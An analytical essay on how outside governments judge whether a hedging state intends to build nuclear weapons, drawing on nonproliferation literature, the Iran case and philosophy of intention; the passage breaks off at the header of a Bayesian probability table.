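# The undecided hedger problem: judging weapons intent when a state has not decided

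## How outsiders judge whether a state wants nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) counts about thirty that explored getting them between the 1950s and the 1980s. Most of those that came close stopped short or turned back. Other governments seldom learn about such explorations from the state itself. Intelligence agencies, rival governments and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) try to infer what the state wants from what they can observe.

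Iran is the best-known recent case. By October 2023 it could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, a 2026 article on Iran's use of its nuclear program. Some of its uranium was already enriched to 60 percent, a level for which Western governments saw no credible civilian use. An analysis in War on the Rocks found the evidence more complicated than many observers' conclusion that Iran was on its way to a bomb. US intelligence agencies judged until mid-2024 that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. They were unsure whether its leaders would make the political decision to build one. Iranian officials began to debate that decision in public in April 2024, as Texas National Security Review's podcast *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope Between Power and Peril* (2026) recounts. Outsiders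 were therefore trying to work out Iran's secret intentions before its officials had settled what to do.

### Fuel plants and bomb plants

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which in practice means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. The processes that produce these materials also have civilian uses, so nuclear power is a standard example of dual-use technology.

Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent, fuel for most power reactors 3 to 5 percent, and weapons-grade uranium about 90 percent. The same machines can produce both reactor fuel and weapons-grade uranium. Carlson (2015), in *"Peaceful" Nuclear Programs and the Problem of Nuclear Latency*, notes that no established enrichment technology has a built-in technical barrier against making bomb material, and that centrifuge plants are especially easy to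 adapt.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes early. A kilogram of uranium-235 is contained in roughly 140 kilograms of natural uranium, 20 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5 percent, 5 kilograms at 20 percent, and little more than 1 kilogram at 90 percent. A plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel has therefore removed most of the unwanted material. Carlson estimates that enriching uranium to 5 percent takes about 70 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and that enriching it to just under 20 percent takes about 90 percent.

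Reactors produce plutonium as they burn uranium, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the spent fuel. The operator can recycle it into new fuel or keep it for a weapon. Weapons-grade plutonium is at least 93 percent plutonium-239, compared with about 55 percent in spent fuel from a normally run power reactor. Removing the fuel early yields a higher percentage, so analysts pay attention to reactors whose design allows this. The IAEA assumes that a first-generation weapon requires 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

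### What the treaty forbids and what inspectors check

The main legal limit is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. In Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. In Article IV, they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, as long as they respect Article II. Article X lets a state leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

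The treaty's drafters defined neither "manufacture" nor "peaceful purposes". A Soviet draft of September 1965 would have banned states from even preparing to manufacture nuclear weapons, but Carlson recounts that the final text omitted this wording. The nearest thing to an agreed reading came from testimony by William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He said that a state probably breaks the treaty if the facts indicate that an activity's purpose is to acquire a nuclear explosive. Building a prototype would be a breach, and so would making parts that have no other use. Enriching uranium or stockpiling fissile material under inspection for a peaceful program would not be a breach by itself. In *What Does Article IV Mean?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2008), James Acton took Foster's testimony to permit almost anything short of building a bomb, provided that the intent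 is peaceful, but added that nobody can determine in practice whether it is.

The lawfulness of a plant can thus depend on what its owner means to do with it, and analysts disagree about how much the treaty allows. Carlson argues that deliberately creating a weapons option is a way of preparing to manufacture weapons, and that governments should treat it as forbidden. Levite and Dalton hold that a state can come within months of a bomb and still comply. They say the negotiators understood this, because many governments would renounce nuclear weapons only if they could keep an option for an emergency. The archives support Levite and Dalton on the history. In a document included in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a State Department analyst warned shortly before the UN approved the treaty that states could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", then withdraw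 and quickly build weapons. Carlson's argument is better read as a proposal for interpreting the treaty now that enrichment technology has spread.

Article III adds safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the IAEA checks a state's declared nuclear material. Inspectors assess whether the state's declaration is correct and complete. They have no routine mandate to investigate warhead design, missiles or military planning, though the UN Security Council can grant one in a particular case. Carlson notes that the agency cannot rule out undeclared activities unless the state has accepted an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

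IAEA inspectors can report that material is missing or that a state has refused them entry, but they cannot directly attest that a weapons program exists. Levite and Dalton conclude from this that a state can use the agency's reports to document how much near-weapons-grade uranium it has lawfully accumulated. Early detection may not help much either. In 2015 Carlson calculated that the very large enrichment plant Iran then planned could make enough material for one weapon in as little as two days, far less time than governments would need to agree on a response.

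### The usual intent indicators

Because the equipment is ambiguous and inspections are limited, analysts turn to intent indicators, which are observable activities or statements that they take as evidence of a state's purpose. Carlson gives one of the fuller lists. Bowen and Moran (2015) apply much of the same evidence to Iran in *Living with nuclear hedging*.

Both works give the most weight to surplus, meaning more enrichment, reprocessing or stored material than the country's reactors can use. A surplus is supposed to show that the plant has some purpose other than making fuel. Carlson reports an industry view that a national enrichment plant pays for itself only if it supplies about twenty reactors, and few countries have that many. Bowen and Moran compare Iran's enrichment capacity with its fuel needs. Iran had some 19,000 centrifuges installed in April 2015, although Russia was to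 fuel both its existing power reactor and the next ones. A government can always answer, as Iran did, that it is building for a larger future reactor fleet.

Outsiders treat secrecy as a sign that a state has something to lose from discovery. Examples include undeclared sites, refusals to admit inspectors and black-market purchases. The law article *What's Intent Got to Do With It?* reports that US officials have even listed unmarked nuclear facilities as a warning sign. Carlson considers black-market purchases especially telling because they bring a civilian program little benefit, cost a lot of money and badly damage its reputation.

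If soldiers or a defense ministry help run a supposedly civilian program, analysts infer that the armed forces expect to benefit from it. In 2011 the IAEA described research at military-related sites in Iran, coordinated by the Ministry of Defence, that was relevant to weaponization, the work of turning nuclear material into a working explosive device. Such research is an indicator in its own right, because a fuel program never needs it. Carlson takes his examples from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran: computer models of nuclear explosions, systems that detonate explosives at many points at once, very fast X-ray cameras, and neutron sources driven by explosives. Many of these items have other uses on their own, and Carlson gives weight mainly to combinations. He also warns that weaponization work may be the first visible sign of a hidden plant for making nuclear material.

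Ballistic missiles are on the list because they are expensive and have limited accuracy, so Carlson reasons that a state developing one may well have a very destructive warhead in mind. The usual benchmark is a range above 300 kilometers with a payload above 500 kilograms. Inferring nuclear intent from missiles looks like the weakest inference on the list. Iran has spent decades building ballistic missiles, and later cruise missiles and drones, and *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* describes that arsenal as a deterrent separate from the nuclear program.

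Analysts closely study what leaders say about nuclear weapons. In February 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organization, compared the country's nuclear work to having made a car's engine and gearbox. Other Iranian officials had for years cited a religious ruling by the supreme leader against nuclear weapons. Levite and Dalton caution that leaders may overstate or understate their interest in weapons, to gain bargaining leverage abroad or to relieve pressure at home, so neither a boast nor a denial is reliable evidence of intent.

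Carlson also counts a state's surroundings as evidence of motive, because a state has more reason to want a bomb if its region is tense and less if it has a strong ally. He would treat any one indicator as a warning and several together as grounds for serious concern, but Levite and Dalton consider single indicators neither reliable nor sufficient. Carlson concedes that some indicators are hard to detect, so finding none is not very reassuring.

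More important here, his list may not distinguish a program meant to produce weapons from one meant only to make weapons possible later. He offers it as a test for both, and surplus uranium, secrecy and weaponization research could accompany either.

### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Levite and Dalton use three terms to separate these possibilities. *Nuclear latency*, as they use it, is the unintended build-up of relevant capabilities through peaceful or other military programs, with no plan to create a weapons option. *Nuclear hedging* is a strategy in which a state develops the capabilities needed to build weapons but chooses not to build them for now. A *nuclear threshold state* has everything it needs to build a first nuclear explosive device about three to six months after its leaders decide to do so. They roughly place a latent state more than two years from a weapon and an ordinary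 hedger more than six months. A state that has made the fissile cores and the other weapon components has arguably passed the threshold, even if it has not assembled them.

They compare the states to mountaineers. Latency is the lower slopes, where people out for a walk mix with people bound for the summit and nobody can tell them apart. The hedging state is higher up, among cliffs and glaciers, where a climber needs equipment and some skill but can still wait or go home without losing much. It has "neither committed to the proliferation journey nor decided against it". The threshold state has reached a base camp just below the peak. It may have planned all along to go to the top, or it may have wanted to get this far and then think. Staying there is possible but expensive and dangerous, and others may try to force the climber up or down.

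Bowen and Moran distinguish hedging from latency by defining it as "nuclear latency with intent", a phrase many later writers have borrowed. The phrase doesn't specify what the state intends, which may be only to have the option of building a bomb. Bowen and Moran applied it to Iran while reporting no evidence of a consensus there in favor of a military program.

The political scientist Vipin Narang has gone furthest in sorting hedgers by what they are waiting for. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, treated hedging as one of four strategies. His book *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) divides it into three types, which Shaw (2022), in a review titled *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, sets out as a sequence of questions. The first is whether the state faces an acute security threat. If it does not, Narang expects *technical hedging*, in which the state develops the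 relevant technology and leaves the weapons question unspoken. If it does, the next question is whether a great power formally guarantees its security. A threatened state with such a guarantee becomes an *insurance hedger*, which will not build weapons now but will "if X happens", where X is typically the loss of the guarantee. Narang's example is Japan. A threatened state with no guarantee and no domestic consensus for the bomb is a *hard hedger*, which already has many of the pieces in place. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* puts Iran between 2023 and 2025 in this group.

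In Shaw's summary, none of the three types has yet decided to build a weapon. But some states do have the concealed plans that agencies look for. Narang expects most states that reach a consensus for the bomb to pursue it in secret, because other countries could stop them if they worked openly.

Other writers use the same words differently. Carlson says latency can be deliberate and, apart from intention, differs from hedging mainly in how soon a weapon could follow. Lund University's Center for Middle Eastern Studies describes latency as a position that Iran "seeks", which Levite and Dalton would call hedging. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* treats latency as a measure of capability alone and notes that "threshold" has no agreed definition. Levite and Dalton include intention in their definition of "threshold", which produces odd results. They think Japan could probably develop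 nuclear weapons within months, yet they see little public evidence of active plans for a weapons option.

From here on, nuclear latency means the capacity to build nuclear weapons, whatever the state's aims. Nuclear hedging means deliberately keeping or developing the option to build nuclear weapons without building any. A threshold state is one that could build a nuclear device within months of deciding to, however it reached that position.

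Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argued that past intelligence estimates attributed weapons intent to states that had little or no real desire for the bomb, largely because analysts had not seriously considered other motives. The undecided hedger problem arises when outsiders read a hedging state's ambiguous nuclear work as evidence of a hidden plan to build weapons, although its leaders may not have decided, even in secret, to build them.

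## What it means for a state to have decided

The claim that a state "intends" to build nuclear weapons can mean at least five things. Its leaders may wish for weapons. They may plan to keep the option of building them. They may have a conditional intention, which is a settled plan to build if a stated event occurs, such as an attack or the loss of an ally. They may have made a weapons decision, which is an authoritative choice to build. Officials may already be carrying out that decision. The usual intent indicators seldom distinguish between these conditions, and a government that mistakes one for another may respond to a plan that does not exist.

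Philosophers of action have long studied similar distinctions in individuals. Their conclusions need some adapting for governments, which have no single mind. But those conclusions provide tests that cannot be drawn from the word "intent".

### From wishing to building

Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, describes an intention as a commitment that shapes later thinking. His example is a plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday. Once he has this plan, he has to work out how to reach the airport. He cannot take the afternoon limousine, because he also plans to meet a friend then. He can still cancel the trip, but he will not normally reconsider it unless something relevant changes.

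A wish has no such effects. Bratman (1984) points out in *Two Faces of Intention* that someone can want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing there is time for only one. Intending to do both would be irrational. Similarly, a prime minister can want a bomb and want to keep an alliance that a bomb would end. To tell a wish from a plan, analysts can look for signs that leaders have started fitting their other plans around getting the bomb.

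A leader can firmly believe that weapons would be best without intending to build them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of a smoker who concludes that the balance of reasons favors quitting but does not intend to quit. The philosopher Richard Holton defines decisions as acts of forming an intention that conclude deliberation, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* reports his view that people often make them without judging the chosen option the best. Evidence of what a leader thinks about the bomb therefore does not establish whether the leader has decided to build one.

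A plan to keep the option of building weapons is a commitment, though a different one from a plan to build them. Ferrero (2016), in *Pro-Tempore Disjunctive Intentions*, imagines a traveler who will go either to a conference in Italy or to a festival in Austria. The events clash, and he does not yet know which he will prefer, so he makes arrangements for both, pays the extra cost and avoids any step that would rule one out. Ferrero regards this as a full intention with its own requirements, and distinguishes it from doing nothing about the matter and seeing what happens.

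For a hedging state, the two incompatible destinations are a nuclear arsenal and continued good standing under the NPT. Leaders who want to keep both available will pay for more enrichment than their reactors need, but will hold back from work that would make it hard to return to a purely civilian program. That restraint is some evidence of an option plan, but it is not conclusive, because a state secretly set on a bomb might show the same restraint to avoid detection. Documents can sometimes settle the matter. Levite and Dalton report that Taiwanese officials explicitly made threshold status their aim early in the program they ran in the 1970s and 1980s, and add that such a strategy lets leaders put off the final choice. Ferrero similarly warns that individuals can use open-ended plans for "massive procrastination" and then face the choice later with much worse consequences.

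Bratman's 1984 paper includes a case that should make analysts careful about inferring a goal from an effort. Someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, aiming at a target in each. The games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, and the player knows this. Trying for both is still reasonable because it raises the chance of hitting one, but the player cannot rationally intend to hit each of them. A government that funds warhead research and arms-control talks at the same time may be in a similar position, and the research alone would not show that it had decided to build a warhead.

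An option plan becomes a conditional intention when leaders settle which event would make them build. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what would happen on the day of that event. Leaders who would meet to consider whether to build have kept an option, but if officials would start building unless someone stopped them, the leaders already have a conditional intention.

The next boundary, between a conditional intention and a weapons decision, depends on the kind of condition. Ferrero (2009), in *Conditional Intentions*, takes his examples from Mozart's opera *Don Giovanni*, in which Donna Elvira sings that she will tear out her lover's heart if she finds him and if he does not return to her. She needs to find him in order to act. The second condition limits what she intends to do, because she will spare him if he comes back. "We will build once we have enough uranium" resembles her first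 condition, and leaders who mean it have made a weapons decision. "We will build if our ally abandons us" resembles her second, and leaders who mean it have not made one while the alliance holds.

This boundary is less sharp than it looks. The legal scholar Gregory Klass observes that seemingly every intention carries unstated conditions. Someone who intends to go to a meeting, for example, does not intend to go if the organizers cancel it or something more important comes up. A weapons decision also has such conditions, since a coup or a generous offer might reverse it. Leaders who have decided, however, take the important conditions as already met and plan on that basis.

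A state begins to carry out its decision when officials do work they would not do merely to keep the option open, such as manufacturing components for an arsenal. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts buying flour and eggs in order to bake with turning on the oven the following week. In nuclear history, no single event marks that second step. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, but Levite and Dalton date its decision to start manufacturing weapons to the late 1980s or early 1990s. Pakistan reportedly began making weapons in the early 1990s while keeping the fissile cores, warheads and delivery vehicles apart. Treating a test explosion as proof of a decision to build an arsenal would have dated India's decision more than a decade too early, while waiting for an assembled bomb would have meant recognizing Pakistan's decision late.

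Some philosophers would resist drawing these lines because they hold, following Elizabeth Anscombe, that to intend something is already to be embarked on doing it. On this view, a person who intends to visit the zoo on Thursday is in a sense on the way, and a state that buys centrifuges might count as on the way to a bomb. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the view has trouble with complicated plans, such as reading a book tonight if there is nothing on the radio. It is hard to say what action a person with that plan is now on the way to performing. A hedging state's plan has the same conditional form, so the view does not give outsiders a reason to call it a bomb program.

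### "We will build if our existence is threatened"

Governments sometimes make conditional statements about nuclear weapons in public. Levite and Dalton cite Saudi leaders, who have said that they will acquire nuclear weapons if Iran does, and Iranian officials have also made conditional statements. Ferrero points out that "I will do it if this happens" is ambiguous, because the speaker may be announcing a plan he already has or predicting one he would form later. Only an announcement expresses a present intention, so whether an intelligence agency could find an intent behind such a statement depends first on which kind it is. Narang's description of insurance hedgers, which will build "if X happens", has the same ambiguity.

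The case for thinking that intent can be discovered is that a conditional intention is in force before its condition is met. Ferrero argues that it is no weaker a commitment than an unconditional one. Whoever holds it must already make the necessary preparations and avoid other plans that would get in the way. A state that really plans to build a weapon if attacked therefore needs material, designs and experts that would survive the attack, and someone with the authority to start. These preparations produce orders, budgets and appointments that a spy could find.

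Efforts to keep the peace would not be evidence against such a plan. In Ferrero's example, Masetto can consistently plan to beat Don Giovanni if he tries to seduce Masetto's fiancée and also do his best to prevent the attempt. A government can likewise negotiate sincerely to avoid a war and still plan to build weapons if war comes.

There is also good reason to doubt that such a statement expresses a conditional intention, since it may come from an unfinished deliberation. Ferrero imagines Donna Anna considering how to avenge her father and thinking, "If Don Giovanni killed my father, I'll kill Don Giovanni". If she then decides to sleep on it, she does not yet have a conditional intention. An official memorandum that recommends building a weapon after an attack could record the same stage in a government's thinking.

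The statement may also be a bluff. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Gregory Kavka considers a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. Retaliation would kill many millions of innocent civilians and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race, so the nation has strong reasons to form the intention but conclusive moral reasons not to carry it out. Kavka argues that a rational and moral agent could not form this intention just by making a pledge. The agent would have to become less rational or less moral, or hand control to people or machines that would certainly retaliate. Bluffing is usually easier, though Kavka thinks an adversary may see through the bluff if the threat comes from a group that has to decide collectively.

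A threat to build weapons differs somewhat from this case because building after an attack might serve the state's interests, so its leaders could sincerely plan to do it. But Kavka's distinction between reasons to intend something and reasons to do it still applies. The threat may deter an attacker today whether or not the leaders would follow through, so they have a motive to make it in either case. If building in wartime would invite another strike, they might no longer have good reason to carry out the threat once attacked.

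The conditions leaders set for building weapons can also be vague, which is probably the most serious difficulty. Leaders who say they will build if their country's existence is threatened may have settled very little, because someone must still judge whether events amount to such a threat, and that person would largely be deciding whether to build. An air raid on an enrichment plant is a clearer condition because officials can recognize it when it happens.

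The answer depends on how much the leaders have fixed in advance. A standing order that names the triggering event, the officials responsible and the first steps is a fact about the present that an agency could find. A sentence in a television interview is much weaker evidence. If the state has made no preparations, such a statement is more likely to be a prediction or a bluff, though Ferrero allows that some conditional intentions require no preparation. An agency that found the order would have found an intention to build if attacked. If its report left out that condition, other governments might attack to stop a program that would not start unless they attacked.

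### Whose intention counts

A dictator's personal commitment comes closest to being the state's commitment, but it is not a weapons decision until it binds officials. Leaders depend on what their staff tell them. Levite and Dalton note that Iraqi nuclear scientists appear to have promised Saddam Hussein faster progress than was technically feasible. An intelligence agency could correctly report a misinformed leader's intention and still badly misjudge what the program would produce.

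It may be unclear whether a cabinet has a common intention at all. Levite and Dalton warn that a leadership may not be "entirely consistent, decisive, unified, or explicit" about its aims. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, sets out what it takes for people to share an intention. Each must intend that they act together, partly through the others' intentions, and that they respond to one another as they go, with detailed plans that fit together. They must correctly believe that each one's commitment depends on the others', and believe that they will succeed if the commitments last. All of this must be in the open among them.

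Suppose three ministers vote every year to fund an enrichment plant. The defense minister wants a bomb, the foreign minister wants something to trade for sanctions relief, and the energy minister wants fuel. They may share an intention to run the plant, but they do not share an intention to build a weapon, because their plans conflict over whether to build one.

Bratman's conditions suit people who act together as equals. Cabinets can also bind ministers who disagree, so a state can make a weapons decision without this much agreement. It needs a procedure, which can matter as much as the ministers' opinions. Christian List and Philip Pettit, theorists of group agency, have studied how majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another. In an invented example, three ministers agree that the state should build weapons only if a neighbor poses a grave threat and the state's own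 ally is unreliable.

| | Is the threat grave? | Is the ally unreliable? | Should we build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minister B | Yes | No | No |
| Minister C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The cabinet will build if it votes on the two reasons and accepts what follows from them, but not if it votes directly on building. Until it uses one of these procedures, it has not decided, and a spy who knew every minister's opinion could not predict the result without knowing which procedure it would use.

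Levite and Dalton say that technical staff may push the boundaries of a program without officials' explicit knowledge or authorization. These staff then have an intention, but the state has made no weapons decision unless someone with authority approves the work. A government that learns of the work and lets it continue is harder to classify. It may want the option the work creates, or it may not have given the matter much attention. South Korean laboratory experiments raised this question.

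Bratman observes that people usually stick to their plans out of habit, without deliberating about whether to reconsider them. An old decision to build weapons could likewise remain in force in a program that no one has reviewed for years, even if no current minister has ever discussed it. But a program can also continue because officials renew its budget every year, even though no one ever chose a purpose for it. To tell these cases apart, an analyst would have to learn whether anyone with authority once decided to build and whether today's officials consider themselves bound by that decision. Leadership changes make this harder because they can alter a program's objectives.

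### Secrets and unmade decisions

In the Smithsonian magazine article *Risks and Riddles*, Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle has an answer, even if nobody on the outside knows it. The number of Soviet missiles was a puzzle, and the United States spent billions of dollars on satellites and other systems to solve puzzles like it. A mystery has no definite answer yet, because the answer depends on the future interaction of many factors. Analysts can only identify the important factors and consider how they might combine.

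A secret order to build nuclear weapons is a puzzle, because the answer exists and a spy could find it. If leaders have not yet decided whether to build them, their eventual choice is a mystery, because there is no decision for a spy to discover. A well-placed source might still be able to report whether they have decided.

Treverton's discussion of Iraq blurs the line between puzzles and mysteries. US intelligence treated Iraq's weapons as a puzzle and got the answer wrong. He suggests that treating them as a mystery might have led analysts to consider Saddam's thinking, and whether he boasted of weapons he lacked because he feared his neighbors more than the United States. That was worth asking, but whether Iraq had the weapons was still a puzzle, and so, for the most part, was whom Saddam feared. Thinking about a leader's motives does not by itself turn a puzzle into a mystery, because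 a question is a mystery only if the state itself has no answer either.

In the first of three invented cases, a president signs an order for officials to start building a bomb on March 1, locks it in a safe and tells nobody. No work has begun, so the usual indicators show no change. She has still made a weapons decision, because she takes every condition as met and is only waiting for the date. Ferrero would call this kind of intention circumstantially unconditional. A spy who opened the safe would learn of her decision but could not be certain that the state would build the bomb, because she could still tear up the order before March 1.

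In another case, a prime minister writes in his diary that the country ought to have the bomb. He has asked nobody to work out how to get one. He is also negotiating an agreement to ship the country's enriched uranium abroad, and he has not considered giving up the talks. He has a wish and an opinion, but neither has affected his other plans. The idea of a partial intention to build doesn't fit him either. Holton argues that people can have partial intentions, and Ferrero replies that ordinary intentions with more complex contents can serve the same purpose, but their dispute is about people who are pursuing competing plans, and the prime minister has no plan for a bomb. His diary would be genuine intelligence, but a foreign agency could easily read too much into it.

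In the last case, a cabinet avoids the subject of nuclear weapons for ten years because discussing it would split the governing coalition. Every year it funds an enrichment plant as part of the energy budget. If the ministers quietly agree to protect the plant so that a later government can choose, they have a plan to keep the option. If they only want to avoid a quarrel, they have no such plan. The plant would look the same to inspectors either way. A full recording of the cabinet's meetings might not mention weapons at all, and a foreign agency that expected to find a secret program could conclude from the silence that the program was well hidden.

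## The argument that there may be no hidden intent to find

When a foreign agency finds no order to build a bomb, either the leaders have hidden the order well or nobody has given one. The case for taking seriously the possibility that no order exists has four premises:

1. Leaving the weapons decision open is often a state's best policy.
2. Keeping an option to build nuclear weapons takes much of the same work as building them.
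3. The usual intent indicators therefore help to tell both hedgers and bomb-builders from states with purely civilian programs, but they barely tell hedgers from bomb-builders.
4. Many hedging states have in fact made no weapons decision.

If all four premises are true, an agency that searches for hidden intent will often find what looks like evidence of it in states whose leaders have not decided whether to build weapons. The argument is about how often analysts will be wrong, and it cannot establish that any particular state is undecided. It also depends heavily on the historical claim in premise 4, because governments do not always follow their best policy.

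### Premise 1: leaving the decision open

Suppose that building a nuclear weapon costs a state 10, counting money, sanctions and damaged alliances. The weapon is worth 30 if a grave threat arises and nothing otherwise, and the chance of such a threat is 0.2. The state's choices then have these expected values:

- Building now: 0.2 × 30 − 10 = −4
- Renouncing weapons: 0
- Hedging at a cost of 1, and building only if the threat arises: 0.2 × (30 − 10) − 1 = 3

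Hedging is better because the state avoids paying for a weapon in the four out of five cases where it would not need one. With these costs, building at once is better only if the chance of a threat is above 0.9.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on generous assumptions. The hedger has to finish its weapon in time once the threat appears. If it has only an even chance of doing so, hedging is worth 0, the same as renouncing. The calculation also assumes that hedging provokes nobody. A 10 percent chance of provoking an attack that lowers the state's payoff by 40 would reduce the value of hedging from 3 to −1.

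The argument so far justifies keeping an option, which is not quite the same as leaving the decision open. The leaders could decide today to build if the threat arises, which would be a conditional intention. Staying undecided is better only if they expect to learn something. Suppose that in a crisis the weapon will be worth either 60 or nothing, with equal chances, and the leaders will not know which until the crisis comes. A fixed plan to build is still worth 3. Waiting, and building only if the weapon is worth 60, is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × (60 − 10) − 1 = 4.

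Leaders also have political reasons to wait. Levite and Dalton observe that a state near the threshold can satisfy hawks, because it has not given up the bomb, and doves, because it has not built one. Its leaders can also retreat without losing face.

Other governments may even reward restraint. According to Levite and Dalton, Sweden's exploration of nuclear weapons in the 1950s brought it American help with civilian nuclear energy and a tacit promise of protection. Italy drew American attention to its joint weapons work with France and Germany, and was later included in NATO's nuclear sharing. The political scientist Tristan Volpe (2023) finds in *Leveraging Latency* that some states won concessions from superpowers by threatening to acquire weapons, but that this failed for many others. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, describes a "sweet spot" between too little latency and too much.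 A state with too little capability cannot make the threat believable, and a state with too much cannot convince others that it will stop in return for concessions. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* places Volpe's sweet spot at the ability to produce fissile material.

The capacity to build nuclear weapons might also deter attacks. In March 1977 General Ivan Kukoč of Yugoslavia warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. He said that whether it started production "depends least of all on Yugoslavia". Matthew Fuhrmann's *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* uses this speech to introduce three ways a state can deter others without a bomb. It can threaten to build weapons if provoked, which would hurt rivals who do not want another nuclear power. It can threaten to build a weapon during a war and then use it. It can also leave rivals unsure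 whether it already has one. In 1991 the American general leading the coalition against Iraq feared that Iraq might have a nuclear device, although it had none.

Fuhrmann acknowledges that this strategy has weaknesses. Because the punishment comes late, an attacker may win the war first, or destroy the program before it produces a weapon. Building a bomb is expensive, so rivals may not believe the threat. The program may also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered a preventive attack on another country's nuclear plants. Fuhrmann expects deterrence to have a chance when rivals know that the state can enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium, and when the state has a great deal at stake. For a threat to build weapons if provoked to work, rivals must also believe that the state will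 not build them if left alone. This gives leaders a reason to leave the choice open, and gives those who have secretly decided a reason to appear undecided.

Other researchers doubt that latency deters at all. Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, compared measures of latency with military and bargaining outcomes and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach, by contrast, had found that latent states were less likely to become targets in disputes. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, still thought that the deterrent benefits might be overstated, but argued that latency could help a state bargain with its allies, citing West Germany's hard bargaining with the United States. The Iranian case supports these doubts about deterrence. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* judges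 that Iran arguably met all of Fuhrmann's conditions between 2023 and 2025, and that its program invited an attack anyway.

This dispute weakens premise 1 as a claim about what is best for states, but it matters less for predicting what they do, since leaders will hedge if they believe hedging protects them. The former US official Christopher Ford (2024), in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, calls latency a slippery concept but accepts that countries appear to gain some deterrence from being very close to having a weapon.

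Few states have stayed at the threshold, which is odd if leaving the decision open is so attractive. Levite and Dalton offer several explanations. Some governments stepped back in exchange for security guarantees. Others concluded that the threshold was nearly as costly and risky as having weapons, and so either built them or settled for a lesser capability. Leaders may also have feared that a large program would gather momentum until no government could stop it. Because staying at the threshold is expensive, the premise is more plausible for modest hedging, where a state keeps a plant and some expertise and thinks about the bomb only when its circumstances change.

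### Premise 2: the work that hedgers and bomb-builders share

The slowest part of making a bomb is producing the fissile material. Fuhrmann reports that countries have needed about ten years on average from starting enrichment or reprocessing to produce significant quantities. Eighteen countries have tried to develop centrifuge enrichment, and only seven have succeeded, taking an average of fifteen years to get a large plant. A state that waited for a crisis before starting would probably get its weapon long after the crisis had ended, so a hedger has to do the same work in advance as a state that has decided to build.

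The overlap extends well beyond fissile material. Levite and Dalton list five areas in which a threshold state needs some capability:

- fissile material
- weaponization, including fitting the parts into a working system
- delivery vehicles
- militarization, meaning the armed forces' ability to deploy, protect and use the weapons
- a strategy for holding the option and using it politically

They also expect a threshold state to have a plan for turning all this into weapons quickly if its leaders choose to. A spy could therefore steal a genuine, detailed bomb-building plan from a government that has not decided to build a bomb.

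How much work a hedging program shares with a bomb program depends on how quickly the state wants to be able to build a bomb. A government content to be two years away can do without warhead research and military planning, so its program will look quite different from a bomb program. If it wants to be three months away, it must do nearly all the same work. Premise 2 is therefore strongest for threshold states, which are also the ones that worry other governments most.

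Fuhrmann thinks that even a highly industrialized country without any enrichment or reprocessing might build a weapon in less than a year if it made this its top national priority. Such a country would have a weapons option with almost no visible nuclear work, so agencies would be unlikely to mistake it for a state with a secret bomb program.

Critics can object that some acts make sense only after a decision to build. Levite and Dalton name several steps with few peaceful uses, including enriching uranium beyond 20 percent, converting uranium or plutonium to metal and casting that metal. These steps are strong evidence against a purely civilian purpose but weaker evidence that a state has decided to build, because an undecided hedger may take them to shorten the time to a weapon. Fuhrmann expects restrained states to avoid explosives work with no other use and the preparation of a test site.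 Yet even test sites have been unreliable evidence of a decision to build. Brazil prepared two shafts for nuclear explosions but never used them, sealed the site's shaft in 1990 and acquired no weapons. South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert in 1977, before it had produced any highly enriched uranium, and later built a handful of bombs in secret.

The objection does hold for the last steps toward a weapon. It is hard to see why an undecided government would manufacture fissile cores and weapon components in numbers. But this work comes late and is much harder to observe than an enrichment plant.

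### Premise 3: what the indicators can separate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, shows how much this overlap matters. Suppose an analyst starts with a 70 percent chance that a state's program is purely civilian, a 25 percent chance that the state is an undecided hedger and a 5 percent chance that it has decided to build weapons. The analyst then sees a typical group of signs, such as surplus enrichment and some secrecy. A civilian program would produce those signs 5 percent of the time, an undecided hedger 60 percent of the time, and a state that has decided to build weapons 90 percent of the time. To get the revised probabilities, the analyst multiplies each starting probability by the corresponding chance of the signs, then divides each result by the sum of all three, 0.230.

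| The state's real condition | Starting probability | Chance of the signs | Product | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
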